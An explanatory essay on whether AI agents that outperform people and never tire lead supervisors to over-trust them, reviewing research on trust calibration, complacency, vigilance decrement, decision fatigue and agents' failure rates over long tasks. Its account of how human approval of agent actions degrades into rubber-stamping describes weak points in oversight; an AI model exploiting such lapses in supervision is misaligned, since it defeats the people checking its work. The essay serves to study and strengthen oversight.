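# Does an AI agent that outperforms people and never tires lead them to over-trust it?

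## What does it mean to over-trust an agent that outperforms people?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. Agents do not tire, and they outperform people on a growing number of tasks, so people may stop checking an agent's work too early.

A software developer might use an agent to move a company's billing system to a new database. Before the agent edits a file or runs a command, she sees the proposed action and can allow or refuse it. She reads the first ten proposals line by line and finds nothing wrong. By mid-afternoon she is skimming. The hundredth proposal, a command that deletes a folder of temporary files, looks much like the forty before it, and she allows it within a second.

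She may not have done anything wrong. We can't tell from the click alone how often the agent gets such commands wrong, how often she thinks it does, how much harm a bad deletion would do, or whether she approved the command because she was confident in it or because she was tired by four o'clock. Researchers who study how people work with machines had separate terms for most of these things long before AI agents existed, and the argument about tireless agents is hard to assess without them.

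### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an action

The developer is the agent's supervisor, meaning the person who answers for its work and can check, correct or stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes "human in the loop" as an approach in which people keep the authority to decide by reviewing and approving actions before the system executes them. This is formally the developer's role, but reviewing and approving are separate acts, and if she approves an action with a one-second click, she has hardly reviewed it.

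*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definition of trust is still widely cited, defines it as the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or another human being, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. By this definition, the developer trusts the AI agent if she expects it to do the task well.

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman instead define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which Lee and See describe as the most widely accepted definition at the time they wrote. Some writers go further and count the vulnerable state itself as trust. Lee and See object that these definitions confuse trust with other things that move people to act, such as workload or self-confidence. They use a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions,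 and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

Most of that sequence appears in the developer's afternoon. Her belief is the agent's perceived reliability, the share of cases in which she thinks it does this kind of task correctly. Actual reliability is the share in which it does. Her trust rests on that belief, and her reliance is acting on the agent's work without redoing or checking it. Lee and See admit that treating reliance as all or nothing is a simplification. For example, a developer approving the agent's work can read every line, read none, or do something in between, such as skimming, spot-checking, or running the tests and looking only at what fails.

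Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". They mention operators who trust a machine and intend to use it but lack the time to switch it on. With agents, the reverse can easily happen. A developer who has little faith in the agent but faces a five o'clock release deadline may approve everything it does. She relies on the agent without trusting it, and her log of approvals looks the same as that of someone who trusts it fully.

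Over-trust is more trust than the agent's reliability on the task warrants. Lee and See plot a person's trust against the system's capability, with a diagonal line where the two match. They use "calibration" to mean how closely a person's trust follows that line. Over-trust is the area above the line, and distrust is the area below it.

The standard terms for the behaviour that follows come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is overreliance on automation, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Neither word implies bad intent. In Lee and See's example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In their example of disuse, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the potential benefit.

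Parasuraman and Riley also use the term "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance. The operator's job then tends to become a by-product of the automation. An approval screen might be an example if it interrupts a developer a hundred times in an afternoon because approving was the one task the designers could not hand to the agent. In that case, the developer's state of mind may not fully explain how they handle the approvals.

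### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes call for, though the definition is not fully settled. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) finds broad agreement on three elements: a person monitors an automated system, the person does so less often than some normative rate, and failures result. Researchers have often inferred complacency from a missed error, but Merritt and colleagues note that this is somewhat circular, because it makes the supposed outcome of complacency part of its definition. They describe an alternative, which is to compare how often a person monitors with how often it would be optimal to monitor.

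For agents, it seems clearly better to judge complacency by whether a supervisor checks as much as the stakes warrant than by whether she misses errors. A supervisor who checks a tenth of what she should is complacent even if the agent happens to make no mistakes that month. A supervisor who checks enough may still miss something without being complacent.

Complacency is also distinct from trust, though the two tend to go together. Merritt and colleagues point out that a person's other work can pull attention away from monitoring even when trust is low.

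Automation bias is the mistake itself, either following a machine's wrong output or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Researchers call the first kind an error of commission. Approving the deletion in the hundredth command would have been one if the folder had contained live invoices. The second kind is an error of omission, as when the agent skips every invoice in a foreign currency and the developer looks no further because its closing summary reports no problems. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* applies this older vocabulary to AI agents and describes automation bias as deferring to a system's output even when contradictory evidence is available.

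The two concepts overlap considerably. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the studies on both, notes that researchers had typically considered them separately and proposes a single model based on attention. But one can occur without the other. A supervisor may check an agent's faulty proposed change carefully enough, doubt it, and approve it anyway because the agent is usually right.

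### Better than a person, worse than believed

An agent can outperform people and still be over-trusted. On 1,000 tasks of one kind, a person who gets 95% right makes 50 errors, and an agent that gets 99% right makes 10. If the agent's supervisor believes it gets 99.9% right, she expects only 1 error.

The agent makes a fifth of the person's errors and ten times as many as its supervisor thinks. It is superior and still over-trusted.

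Comparing the agent's 10 errors per thousand tasks with a person's 50 helps decide who should do the work. How much of that work to check depends on the gap between the agent's 10 errors and the 1 its supervisor expects. Even strong evidence that the agent outperforms people doesn't show how large that gap is. A better agent doesn't automatically close it either. If actual reliability rises to 99.9% and the supervisor comes to believe it is 99.99%, she still underestimates the error rate by a factor of ten, although the damage is smaller because unexpected errors fall from nine per thousand tasks to about one.

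People do not necessarily over-trust an agent that outperforms them, either. A supervisor might assume that the 99% agent makes 50 errors per thousand because she would make about that many herself. She then trusts the agent too little and will probably redo work that was fine. Someone over-trusts an agent that does worse than a person, such as one that makes 100 errors per thousand, only if they expect fewer than 100.

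What would surprise the developer shows how reliable she believes the agent is, though she has no figure like 99.9% in mind. If each of the hundred actions in her afternoon has a 99% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At 99.9% per action, it would be about 10%. So if the true rate is 99%, the day's log will more likely than not contain a bad action, and a developer who would be startled to find one expects too much of the agent.

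An overall percentage also hides differences between tasks. Lee and See use the term "specificity" for how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment and not just to the system as a whole. Suppose that 950 of the 1,000 tasks are routine and 50 are unusual, and that the agent makes 4 errors on the routine tasks and 6 on the unusual ones. The total is still 10 errors, or 99% reliability overall. A supervisor who expects 99% reliability on every kind of task is right on average, but she over-trusts the agent on the unusual tasks, where its reliability is 88%. If the person's 95% holds for unusual tasks too, the person is more reliable than the agent on those tasks.

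This is why the definition of over-trust refers to the task at hand, a qualification that matters for AI systems. Bengio and colleagues describe the capabilities of leading systems as "jagged", meaning that a system may excel at some difficult tasks and fail at others that look simpler. In February 2026, they listed recovering from basic errors in longer workflows among the weak points. When a human colleague succeeds at hard work, it is reasonable to infer that they can do the easy work too. Making the same inference about an agent can lead a supervisor to over-trust it, even one who has watched it closely and remembers its record correctly.

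### The argument in five steps

The case for thinking that agents which outperform people lead them to over-trust runs as follows.

1. People's performance declines with time on task.
2. A well-trained agent's performance does not decline, and it is at a higher level to begin with.
3. People notice this, or assume it.
4. They therefore check the agent's work less.
5. They check it less than the agent's actual error rate warrants.

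The conclusion, as worded, describes complacency. Over-trust is the explanation on offer for it, and there are others.

People tire, which makes the agent look good beside the person who would otherwise do the task, but it also affects the person supervising the agent. In a monitoring task, people get worse at detecting rare signals as time goes on, an effect called "vigilance decrement", and an agent's occasional error in a long run of good work is a rare signal. By the hundredth approval, the developer may miss errors even though her opinion of the agent hasn't changed. A tired supervisor needs a break or fewer prompts, while an over-trusting one needs better information about the agent.

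An agent does not get tired, but its performance may still decline over a long task. The relevant measure is the hazard rate, the chance that an agent or a person fails at the next step, given no failure so far. Fatigue is one reason for this rate to rise, but an agent's rate might rise without fatigue as the work grows longer and more tangled.

"Notice, or assume" covers two different ways of reaching the same belief. Lee and See sort the information behind trust into performance (what the system has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). They add that reputation and gossip can shape trust before a person has any contact with the system. A supervisor who notices is relying on performance, while one who assumes may be relying on a colleague's enthusiasm. Even noticing is fallible because of silent failures, which are wrong results that look finished and trigger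 no error message or failed test. If the agent makes ten errors per thousand results and nine are silent, the supervisor sees only one, so the agent appears to her to be 99.9% accurate.

The first four steps are empirical claims. Researchers can measure how people and agents perform over time, ask people what they believe about an agent, and record how much they check its work. The "therefore" in the fourth step means that the belief causes people to check less. This is also an empirical claim, but it is harder to establish because a deadline or tiredness could have the same effect.

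The move from the fourth step to the fifth differs in kind from the earlier ones. Suppose a supervisor begins by expecting 50 errors per thousand tasks, watches the agent for a month, revises her estimate to the correct 10, and halves her checking. All of the first four steps may be true of her, but her trust is now more accurate than before, and nothing yet shows that she checks too little. Merritt and colleagues report the view that turning attention away from a highly reliable system may be a rational strategy, even though it can delay or prevent the discovery of the system's errors.

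To judge whether people check an agent too little, and not merely less, we need a standard for how much checking is enough. It should weigh the time and effort a check takes against the harm from the errors it would catch. We can measure things like the agent's error rate and the share of errors that a check finds, but someone still has to decide how much a missed error matters. Spending one second on the developer's hundredth command may have been enough if the folder held temporary files and the company keeps backups. If the folder might have held the only copy of last year's invoices, one second was too short, even with a far better agent.

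## How far does human performance fall with time on task?

People get worse at watching for rare events as time passes. In the classic laboratory studies, their detection rate fell by about ten percentage points on average, mostly in the first half hour. The evidence from professionals at work is more mixed, and some of it suggests the opposite. The argument's first step, that human performance falls with time on task, is therefore better supported for people watching a screen than for human work in general.

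### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne observers on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips of German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection* (National Academies Press), the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

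The test Mackworth described in 1948 used a large clock face with a single pointer that moved in steps and occasionally jumped two steps at once. The observer had to report each double jump. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives a rate of about 12 double jumps per half hour, in sessions that usually lasted two hours.

Accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Klein and Feltmate (2025) add in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, that a half-hour break or even a telephone call could reduce or remove the decline. Feedback on performance had the same effect, but urging people to be especially attentive did not help.

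Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 later studies that used simple visual signals. Performance fell by an average of 10 percentage points, with half of the drop in the first 15 minutes and nearly all of it by 35 minutes.

That average is rough. When Teichner plotted all 37 studies together, he saw almost no relation between time and detection. A pattern appeared only when he grouped the studies by how well people did at the start. Few experimenters had measured that starting level properly, so he estimated it from the best score in the first half hour. About as many studies showed losses above ten points as below. In the unsmoothed curves, people who began at 90 to 99% detection seemed to level off near 70%. He left out experiments with a continuously sweeping clock hand, where the losses were usually far larger, and he attributed the difference to eye fatigue.

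### Seeing less or reporting less

An observer who reports fewer signals may have become worse at telling them from ordinary events. Or she may see them as well as ever but want to be surer before she reports one. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by counting false alarms as well as hits. Its measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve.

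Suppose an observer catches 80% of signals and raises a false alarm on 5% of ordinary events, which gives her a d′ of about 2.5. An hour later she catches only 70%. If her false alarms have dropped to 2.5%, her d′ is unchanged and she has only become more cautious. If they are still at 5%, her d′ has fallen to about 2.2 and she has become worse at telling signals from ordinary events.

Researchers have argued since the early 1960s about which of these happens. Klein and Feltmate recount that John Swets reviewed the experiments in the 1970s and found that growing caution almost always explained part of the decline and frequently all of it. Where sensitivity did fall significantly, it fell by about 20%. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of 138 experimental conditions, with an average effect size of 0.71.

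Klein and Feltmate give two reasons to doubt that this is conclusive. First, observers in these experiments raise so few false alarms that estimates of sensitivity (d′) are unreliable. Second, someone who looks away or daydreams for a few minutes produces neither hits nor false alarms, which is hard to distinguish from being both more cautious and less sensitive.

Some of the caution may not be a failing, because observers may simply learn how rare the signals are, as the National Academies Press chapter suggests. Teichner notes that experimenters generally gave people a short practice period in which signals were much more frequent than in the test. People who expect many signals and then meet few will report fewer, even if they aren't tired.

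### Worn out or bored

*Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) argues that performance drops during continuous monitoring because watching drains a limited supply of mental resources and leaves no time for it to recover. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* describes this as the predominant account. The main alternative is that performance drops because monitoring is so dull that people's minds wander.

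If monitoring drains mental resources, performance should fall more steeply when the monitoring is more demanding. Some experiments fit this prediction. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* cites one in which accuracy fell more over time when people had to hold locations in memory, and others in which performance declined significantly on tasks that used both spatial and verbal memory. People also find monitoring stressful, which fits poorly with the view that it demands too little of them.

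But other demanding tasks produced little or no decline. The National Academies Press chapter describes experiments by Adams and colleagues in which people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours. They missed a fair number of signals throughout, but their performance hardly got worse. Later work suggested that this benefit of extra demand is limited and that too much demand brings the decline back.

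*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reports that mind wandering increases with time on task. It also describes a flight simulator study in which pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation, when they had no interaction with the system. Mackworth's telephone call also seems to favour the mind-wandering account, since it is hard to see how answering a phone would restore a depleted supply of attention.

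A compromise called resource-control theory holds that the supply of attention stays constant while a person's control over it weakens, so more of it goes to unrelated thoughts. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* reports the fall in control that this theory predicts. The evidence doesn't yet rule out the other two accounts, and more than one may be right, depending on the task.

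None of these accounts mentions trust, which fits the earlier point that a supervisor can start to miss errors without trusting the agent more. Mackworth's observers knew that the clock would make double jumps and that their job was to report them, but they still missed more as the session went on.

### Sleep, the body clock and rare targets

Time on task is easy to confuse with other things that people call fatigue, most obviously lack of sleep. Researchers often measure the effects of sleep loss with the psychomotor vigilance task, in which a person responds as fast as possible when a timer appears. Klein and Feltmate report moderate to large effects from losing about four hours' sleep or a whole night's, even in tests as short as three minutes. A sleepy supervisor can therefore be slow on her first approval of the day.

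Alertness also rises and falls with the body clock. Even someone who slept well and has just started work may be less alert at some hours than at others, so a difference between morning and afternoon does not by itself show that the work caused fatigue.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they aren't tired. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people search a series of images for targets. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

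Experience doesn't stop people from missing rare targets. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that trained screeners miss them too. In an experiment reported in *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, readers missed 30% of cancers when they came up at the low rate of ordinary screening, but only 12% of the same cancers when cancers were common. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

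As an agent improves, its errors become rarer and so probably harder to catch, but far fewer can still get through. Wolfe's figures give a rough illustration, although approving an agent's actions is not the same as searching an image. If 100 of an agent's 1,000 actions are wrong and its supervisor misses 16% of those errors, 16 get through. If a better agent gets only 10 wrong and the supervisor misses 30%, 3 get through.

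People may miss rare targets because they get bored and their minds wander. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task or something else. Once they accounted for the answers, how rare the T was added little to their predictions of who missed it.

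Dewis and colleagues did not expect so strong a result, and they conclude more mildly that rarity probably also has some direct effect. The models that left this effect out were usually only slightly better than those that included it. The researchers did not assign people to daydream, so the study can't fully establish that daydreaming caused the misses.

### Doctors at the end of a shift

Studies of doctors are more realistic than laboratory tests, because doctors work for longer than a laboratory session lasts and look for things that matter. In *Long Radiology Workdays Reduce Detection and Accommodation Accuracy*, Krupinski and colleagues (2010) had 40 radiologists look for fractures before and after a day of reading scans. Their accuracy showed a small but real drop, from 0.885 to 0.852, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

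Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Adenomas Are Detected More Often in Morning Than in Afternoon Colonoscopy*, Sanaka and colleagues (2009) found at least one adenoma in 29.3% of morning patients and 25.3% of afternoon patients. The drop could come from the hours a doctor has already worked, but also from the doctor's body clock or from differences between the patients. Gurudu and colleagues (2011) found no difference between morning and afternoon at a clinic where doctors worked half-day blocks, so the afternoon doctors had not been working since morning. This suggests that hours worked matter more than the time of day.

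The largest study found no significant change in the share of cancers that experts caught as they worked through a batch of mammograms. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed 360 experts as they read mammograms from more than a million women. The experts also got faster and raised fewer false alarms over the course of a batch, and their performance as measured by signal detection theory improved.

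This seriously undermines any claim that human performance always declines with time on task. Cancers are rare in screening and the work is repetitive, so the decline seen in the laboratory should have appeared here if it carried over to skilled work. It could still appear in longer sessions or among people with less practice. National Academies Press describes an experiment in which several hundred practice trials made a detection task automatic, and performance then stayed stable through the session. Reading mammograms may be similarly automatic for experts, but reviewing unfamiliar commands from an agent probably isn't for a developer.

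### Decision fatigue

Supervisors make decisions as well as watch, and the best-known evidence that making decisions tires people comes from Israeli parole hearings. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, examined 1,112 rulings by eight judges. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero within each session and returned to about 65% after a food break. They attributed this to tired judges falling back on the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he is.

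An effect that large should arouse suspicion. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) objected that the cases were not in random order. Prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session, and they win parole less often. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation.

*The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) used simulations to show that judges' planning around breaks could produce much of the apparent effect. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will hear more of the short, unfavourable ones at the end of a session, even if she is not tired.

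In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson and colleagues (2025) report a far larger test on staff at a national telephone service who judge how urgently callers need care. Scheduling made the staff's level of fatigue close to random in parts of the data. Decision fatigue was expected to make staff fall back on their own habitual answers and rate cases as more urgent, but the data favoured no change in either.

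The parole study is therefore weak evidence that a developer's hundredth approval must be worse than her tenth. The vigilance experiments are better evidence, but only to the extent that her work resembles Mackworth's clock. The resemblance is weak if she reads each proposal, asks questions and sometimes edits the code herself, but much closer if she spends all afternoon just looking at near-identical prompts and clicking "allow".

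## Do AI agents hold their level over long work?

AI agents fail more often on long tasks than on short ones, but this doesn't show that they tire. An agent that is as good at its last step as at its first will still fail more often on long tasks, because they contain more steps where it can fail. Researchers disagree about whether agents also become more likely to fail at each step as the work goes on. The argument's second claim, that a well-trained agent's performance does not decline, may therefore be true of single steps, but it is wrong for long tasks as a whole.

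### Compounding

If an agent takes a hundred actions, each 99% likely to be right, it has a 63% chance of making at least one error. If one error ruins a database migration, the developer's agent completes only about 37% of such jobs. The chance of an error grows with the number of steps, even though each step is equally risky.

An agent that tired would have a rising hazard rate, meaning its chance of failing at the next step would increase as it worked. If that chance rose evenly from 1% to 2% over a 100-step job, the agent would finish about 22% of such jobs. An agent with a steady hazard rate of 1.5% would also finish about 22%, so a supervisor who only counts finished jobs can't tell which of these agents she has.

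Mistakes are usually less damaging in real work because agents run tests, read error messages and go back to fix things. The risk that matters is therefore that an agent makes a mistake and doesn't repair it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the best-known measure of how agents handle long work, attributes their progress mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes.

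### A half-life for agents

That measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives agents a set of mostly software tasks, times human experts on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating each agent's success rate to the time the experts took. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in expert time, at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds on about half the tasks that take an expert an hour, however fast the agent works.

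Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for these curves. Perhaps an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, h, and the chance of success on a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. In Ord's example, an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

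The formula puts the 80% horizon at ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 half-lives, or nearly a third. Three tasks in a row, each with an 80% chance of success, have a 0.8³ or 51% chance of all succeeding, so three 80% horizons add up to about one half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, METR had measured horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. That ratio is closer to a quarter, but Ord considered it near enough given how noisy the data were. The 99% horizon is only about a seventieth of the half-life, so an agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take an expert less than a minute.

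If Ord's model is right, an agent that has worked for six hours without failing is no more likely to fail in the next minute than one that has just started.

People did better on METR's longer tasks than they would have if their chance of failing had stayed constant over time. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant chance of failing would imply a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that the results pool people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

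### Does the hazard fall?

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers and medical statisticians use when a hazard may change over time:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k).

Here s sets the scale and k sets the shape. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If k is below 1, the hazard falls. If k is above 1, it rises, as it does for a car part that wears out.

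Hamilton estimated a shape below 1 for people (about 0.37) and for every model (between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading ones). He inferred that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it gets through the early part of a task without failing, and that people improve in this way more than agents do. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were similar to people in overall error rate, but not in shape. Larger models made fewer errors, but their shape was no closer to the human one.

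Ord was cautious about all this because METR's own curve fitted the data about equally well and there is little evidence on weaker models, which mostly fail right away. But the results convinced him, and he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that he had probably been wrong and that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

With the same 50% horizon, an agent with a lower shape would serve a supervisor better on very long tasks but worse on short ones. By the formulas above, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has a 99% horizon of about ten minutes if its hazard is constant, but under 40 seconds if its shape is 0.6. Ord calls horizons at this level "deeply uncertain", because they are a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's, and the data don't favour either curve.

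Zhao proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (November 2026) that such curves can't show that the hazard falls within a task, however precisely METR measures them. METR compares short tasks with different, longer ones, not the same task at two lengths, and tasks of the same length vary in difficulty.

Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a constant 5% chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a constant 50% chance. In the first hour, the agent fails on 27.5% of all tasks. Most of the failed tasks are hard, so the tasks still running are easier on average. The agent fails on 20.5% of these in the second hour and 14.8% of those still running in the third. The overall hourly failure rate nearly halves, even though the risk for each task stays the same.

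Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao makes it precise, using results long known to demographers and statisticians. With the right mix of difficulty, a Weibull curve with a given shape parameter can come from tasks whose own shape parameter is equal or higher. Hamilton's 0.6 is therefore compatible with a hazard that falls, stays level or rises within each task. The same is true of the 0.37 for people, so tiring or recovering may not explain the difference between people and agents either.

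But if a curve like METR's falls steeply enough, only a rising hazard can explain it in Zhao's model. In METR's older data, Zhao's estimates for two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, are just past that threshold, though Zhao gives no margin of error.

### What repeated runs add

Researchers can learn more by running an agent on the same task more than once. METR has run each model around eight times per task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

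Suppose an agent succeeds on half of all two-hour tasks. Two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time if the agent has a 50% chance on every task, but 50% of the time if it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. Agreement between runs therefore shows how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, which the curve does not show.

Zhao uses this to test whether the hazard changes during a task. Two runs of a task carry twice the risk of one. If the hazard is constant, a single task twice as long also carries twice the risk, so the agent should complete it as often as it succeeds in both runs of the shorter task. If the hazard rises, the second half of the longer task is riskier than the first, so the single task that matches the success rate of two runs is less than twice as long. If the hazard falls, the matching task is more than twice as long. In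 Zhao's model, it is 2^(1/k) times as long, where k is the shape within a task.

For the ten leading models in METR's newer data, Zhao estimates that the matching task is about 1.3 to 1.7 times the original length, which suggests a rising hazard. No model in either the older or the newer data had a 95% confidence interval entirely within the range that indicates a falling hazard.

The evidence for a rise is less consistent. In the older data, the intervals for all five leading models lay entirely on the rising side, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. In the newer data, only five leading models had enough runs for that comparison, and the intervals for three of them lay entirely on the rising side. When Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people, excluding those with estimated times, this was true of none of the ten models.

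Zhao's results also depend on assumptions that METR's data can't verify:

- Runs of the same task succeed or fail independently, given how hard the task is. If something else makes them agree, Zhao's method is biased towards finding a rising hazard.
- The mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.
- METR did not rerun some tasks more than others in a way that distorts the comparison.
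- The success curve has the form that METR fits.

Treating a rising estimate as a sign of tiring also assumes that a two-hour task behaves like the first two hours of a longer one. But long tasks may be harder for agents from the first minute. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes something like this, treating the time a person needs as a difficulty rating, similar to a chess Elo rating, rather than as a count of steps. Zhao accepts that METR's data fit either interpretation. To decide between them, researchers would need to test agents on the same task at several lengths, ideally planting errors to see whether the agents recover.

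Hamilton's and Ord's claim that agents become safer as a task goes on therefore currently has little support. The opposite claim has some support, but only if one accepts many conditions.

### Accuracy from step to step

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) checked each step in 10,664 runs across nine models. The tasks were artificial, such as keeping several account balances up to date through a series of transactions, so a program could check the results exactly. In long runs, accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third.

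In another of Mittal's tasks, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by looking up one link at a time. Seven of the nine models succeeded every time when the chain had two links, but with sixteen links the best model succeeded in a third of its runs.

The fall in accuracy doesn't show that the hazard is rising, though Mittal interprets it that way. The hazard rate concerns only the first failure, whereas per-step accuracy also counts the steps after it. In these runs the first error tended to come about a third of the way through, and the agents rarely recovered from it. An agent that records a wrong balance at step 5 will report wrong balances afterwards even if all its later arithmetic is correct.

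Uncorrected errors can look just like tiring. If an agent has a 5% chance of making its first error at each step and never recovers, it will be right 60% of the time at step 10 and 36% of the time at step 20, even though the 5% chance never changes.

The models Mittal tested are also old or small, including Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and an open model with about a billion parameters. Even the largest, DeepSeek-V3, is well behind the leading models of late 2026, so the exact figures are probably a poor guide to current agents. The tendency of an early mistake to spoil later work is more likely to persist, because it depends on how the steps are connected.

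Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) report a larger study in *Beyond pass@1*. They tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, in 23,392 runs on 396 tasks in coding, web research and document processing. The average success rate fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks that take two hours or more.

The decline depended heavily on the kind of work. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives credit for partly finished tasks, coding scores fell from 0.90 to 0.44, but document processing scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Human time is a poor measure of how much an agent has to do on some document tasks, because tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only four to eight actions from an agent.

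Khanal and colleagues used different tasks at each length, so their results mix the effects of length and difficulty. The model GLM-4.5 Air stopped before completing even the first part in 1% of short tasks and 25% of the longest ones. This suggests that difficulty matters a good deal, because an agent that fails at the first part may just have been given a harder task. Khanal and colleagues instead see it as a sign that one error leads to another.

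They also argue that success fell faster than a constant hazard would predict. They count tasks of 30 minutes to two hours as about four times as long as tasks of up to five minutes, which is too low if length means the time a person would need. Measured that way, success fell much more slowly than a constant hazard implies. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 92.9% of the shortest tasks, so a constant hazard per minute would predict at most 17% on tasks of two hours or more, but it succeeded on 79.8%. By Zhao's argument, this slower decline doesn't show a falling hazard either.

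The study also looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent stops making coherent progress and starts to loop or contradict itself. It flagged one in 19% of the longest runs by DeepSeek V3 and 13% of those by MiniMax M2.5, two of the strongest models. These flags are weak evidence that agents wear out and collapse late in a run, because the detector measures only how varied an agent's recent tool calls are. Its threshold is roughly four different tools in five calls, which an agent working normally could easily reach, and it would not flag an agent stuck repeating one call.

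### Context rot and fresh sessions

As an agent works, its instructions, its earlier messages and the output of every command accumulate in its context, the text that the model reads before each step. Context rot is the decline in the quality of the agent's work as this text grows. It is probably the nearest thing agents have to fatigue, although its cause is the build-up of text, not effort.

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) studied four leading open models on long research tasks. As the context grew, the models more often gave up or settled too early on an answer they were unsure of. The researchers linked this to the accumulated text by removing parts of it, and found that managing the context better reduced the problem.

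But shortening the context can backfire. When Mittal trimmed the history agents could see and kept the number of steps the same, the agents' success fell more steeply with task length than when they could see everything. Khanal and colleagues gave agents a notepad and showed them their notes at every turn, but none of the ten models did better on long tasks and six did worse. Whether shortening helps may depend on what the context contains. A long search fills it with web pages that the agent no longer needs, but an agent halfway through a calculation needs its earlier results.

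A fresh session resets only the agent's context. This removes clutter and any wrong assumption the agent had written there and kept building on, but it doesn't change the model or undo what the agent did to files and databases. If the developer's agent converted the foreign-currency invoices wrongly in the morning, a new session in the afternoon starts from the faulty database, with no record of how the errors got there unless the agent left notes.

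A restart is therefore not much like the half-hour break that restored Mackworth's observers. Khanal and colleagues propose restarting agents from the last checkpoint that someone has verified, to avoid carrying old mistakes forward. They did not test this, and it would require the checking that a tireless agent seemed to make unnecessary.

### Where frontier agents stand

The second step of the argument also claims that agents start at a higher level than people. This is now often true on the kind of task METR uses. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes in 2025. By April 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) had reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

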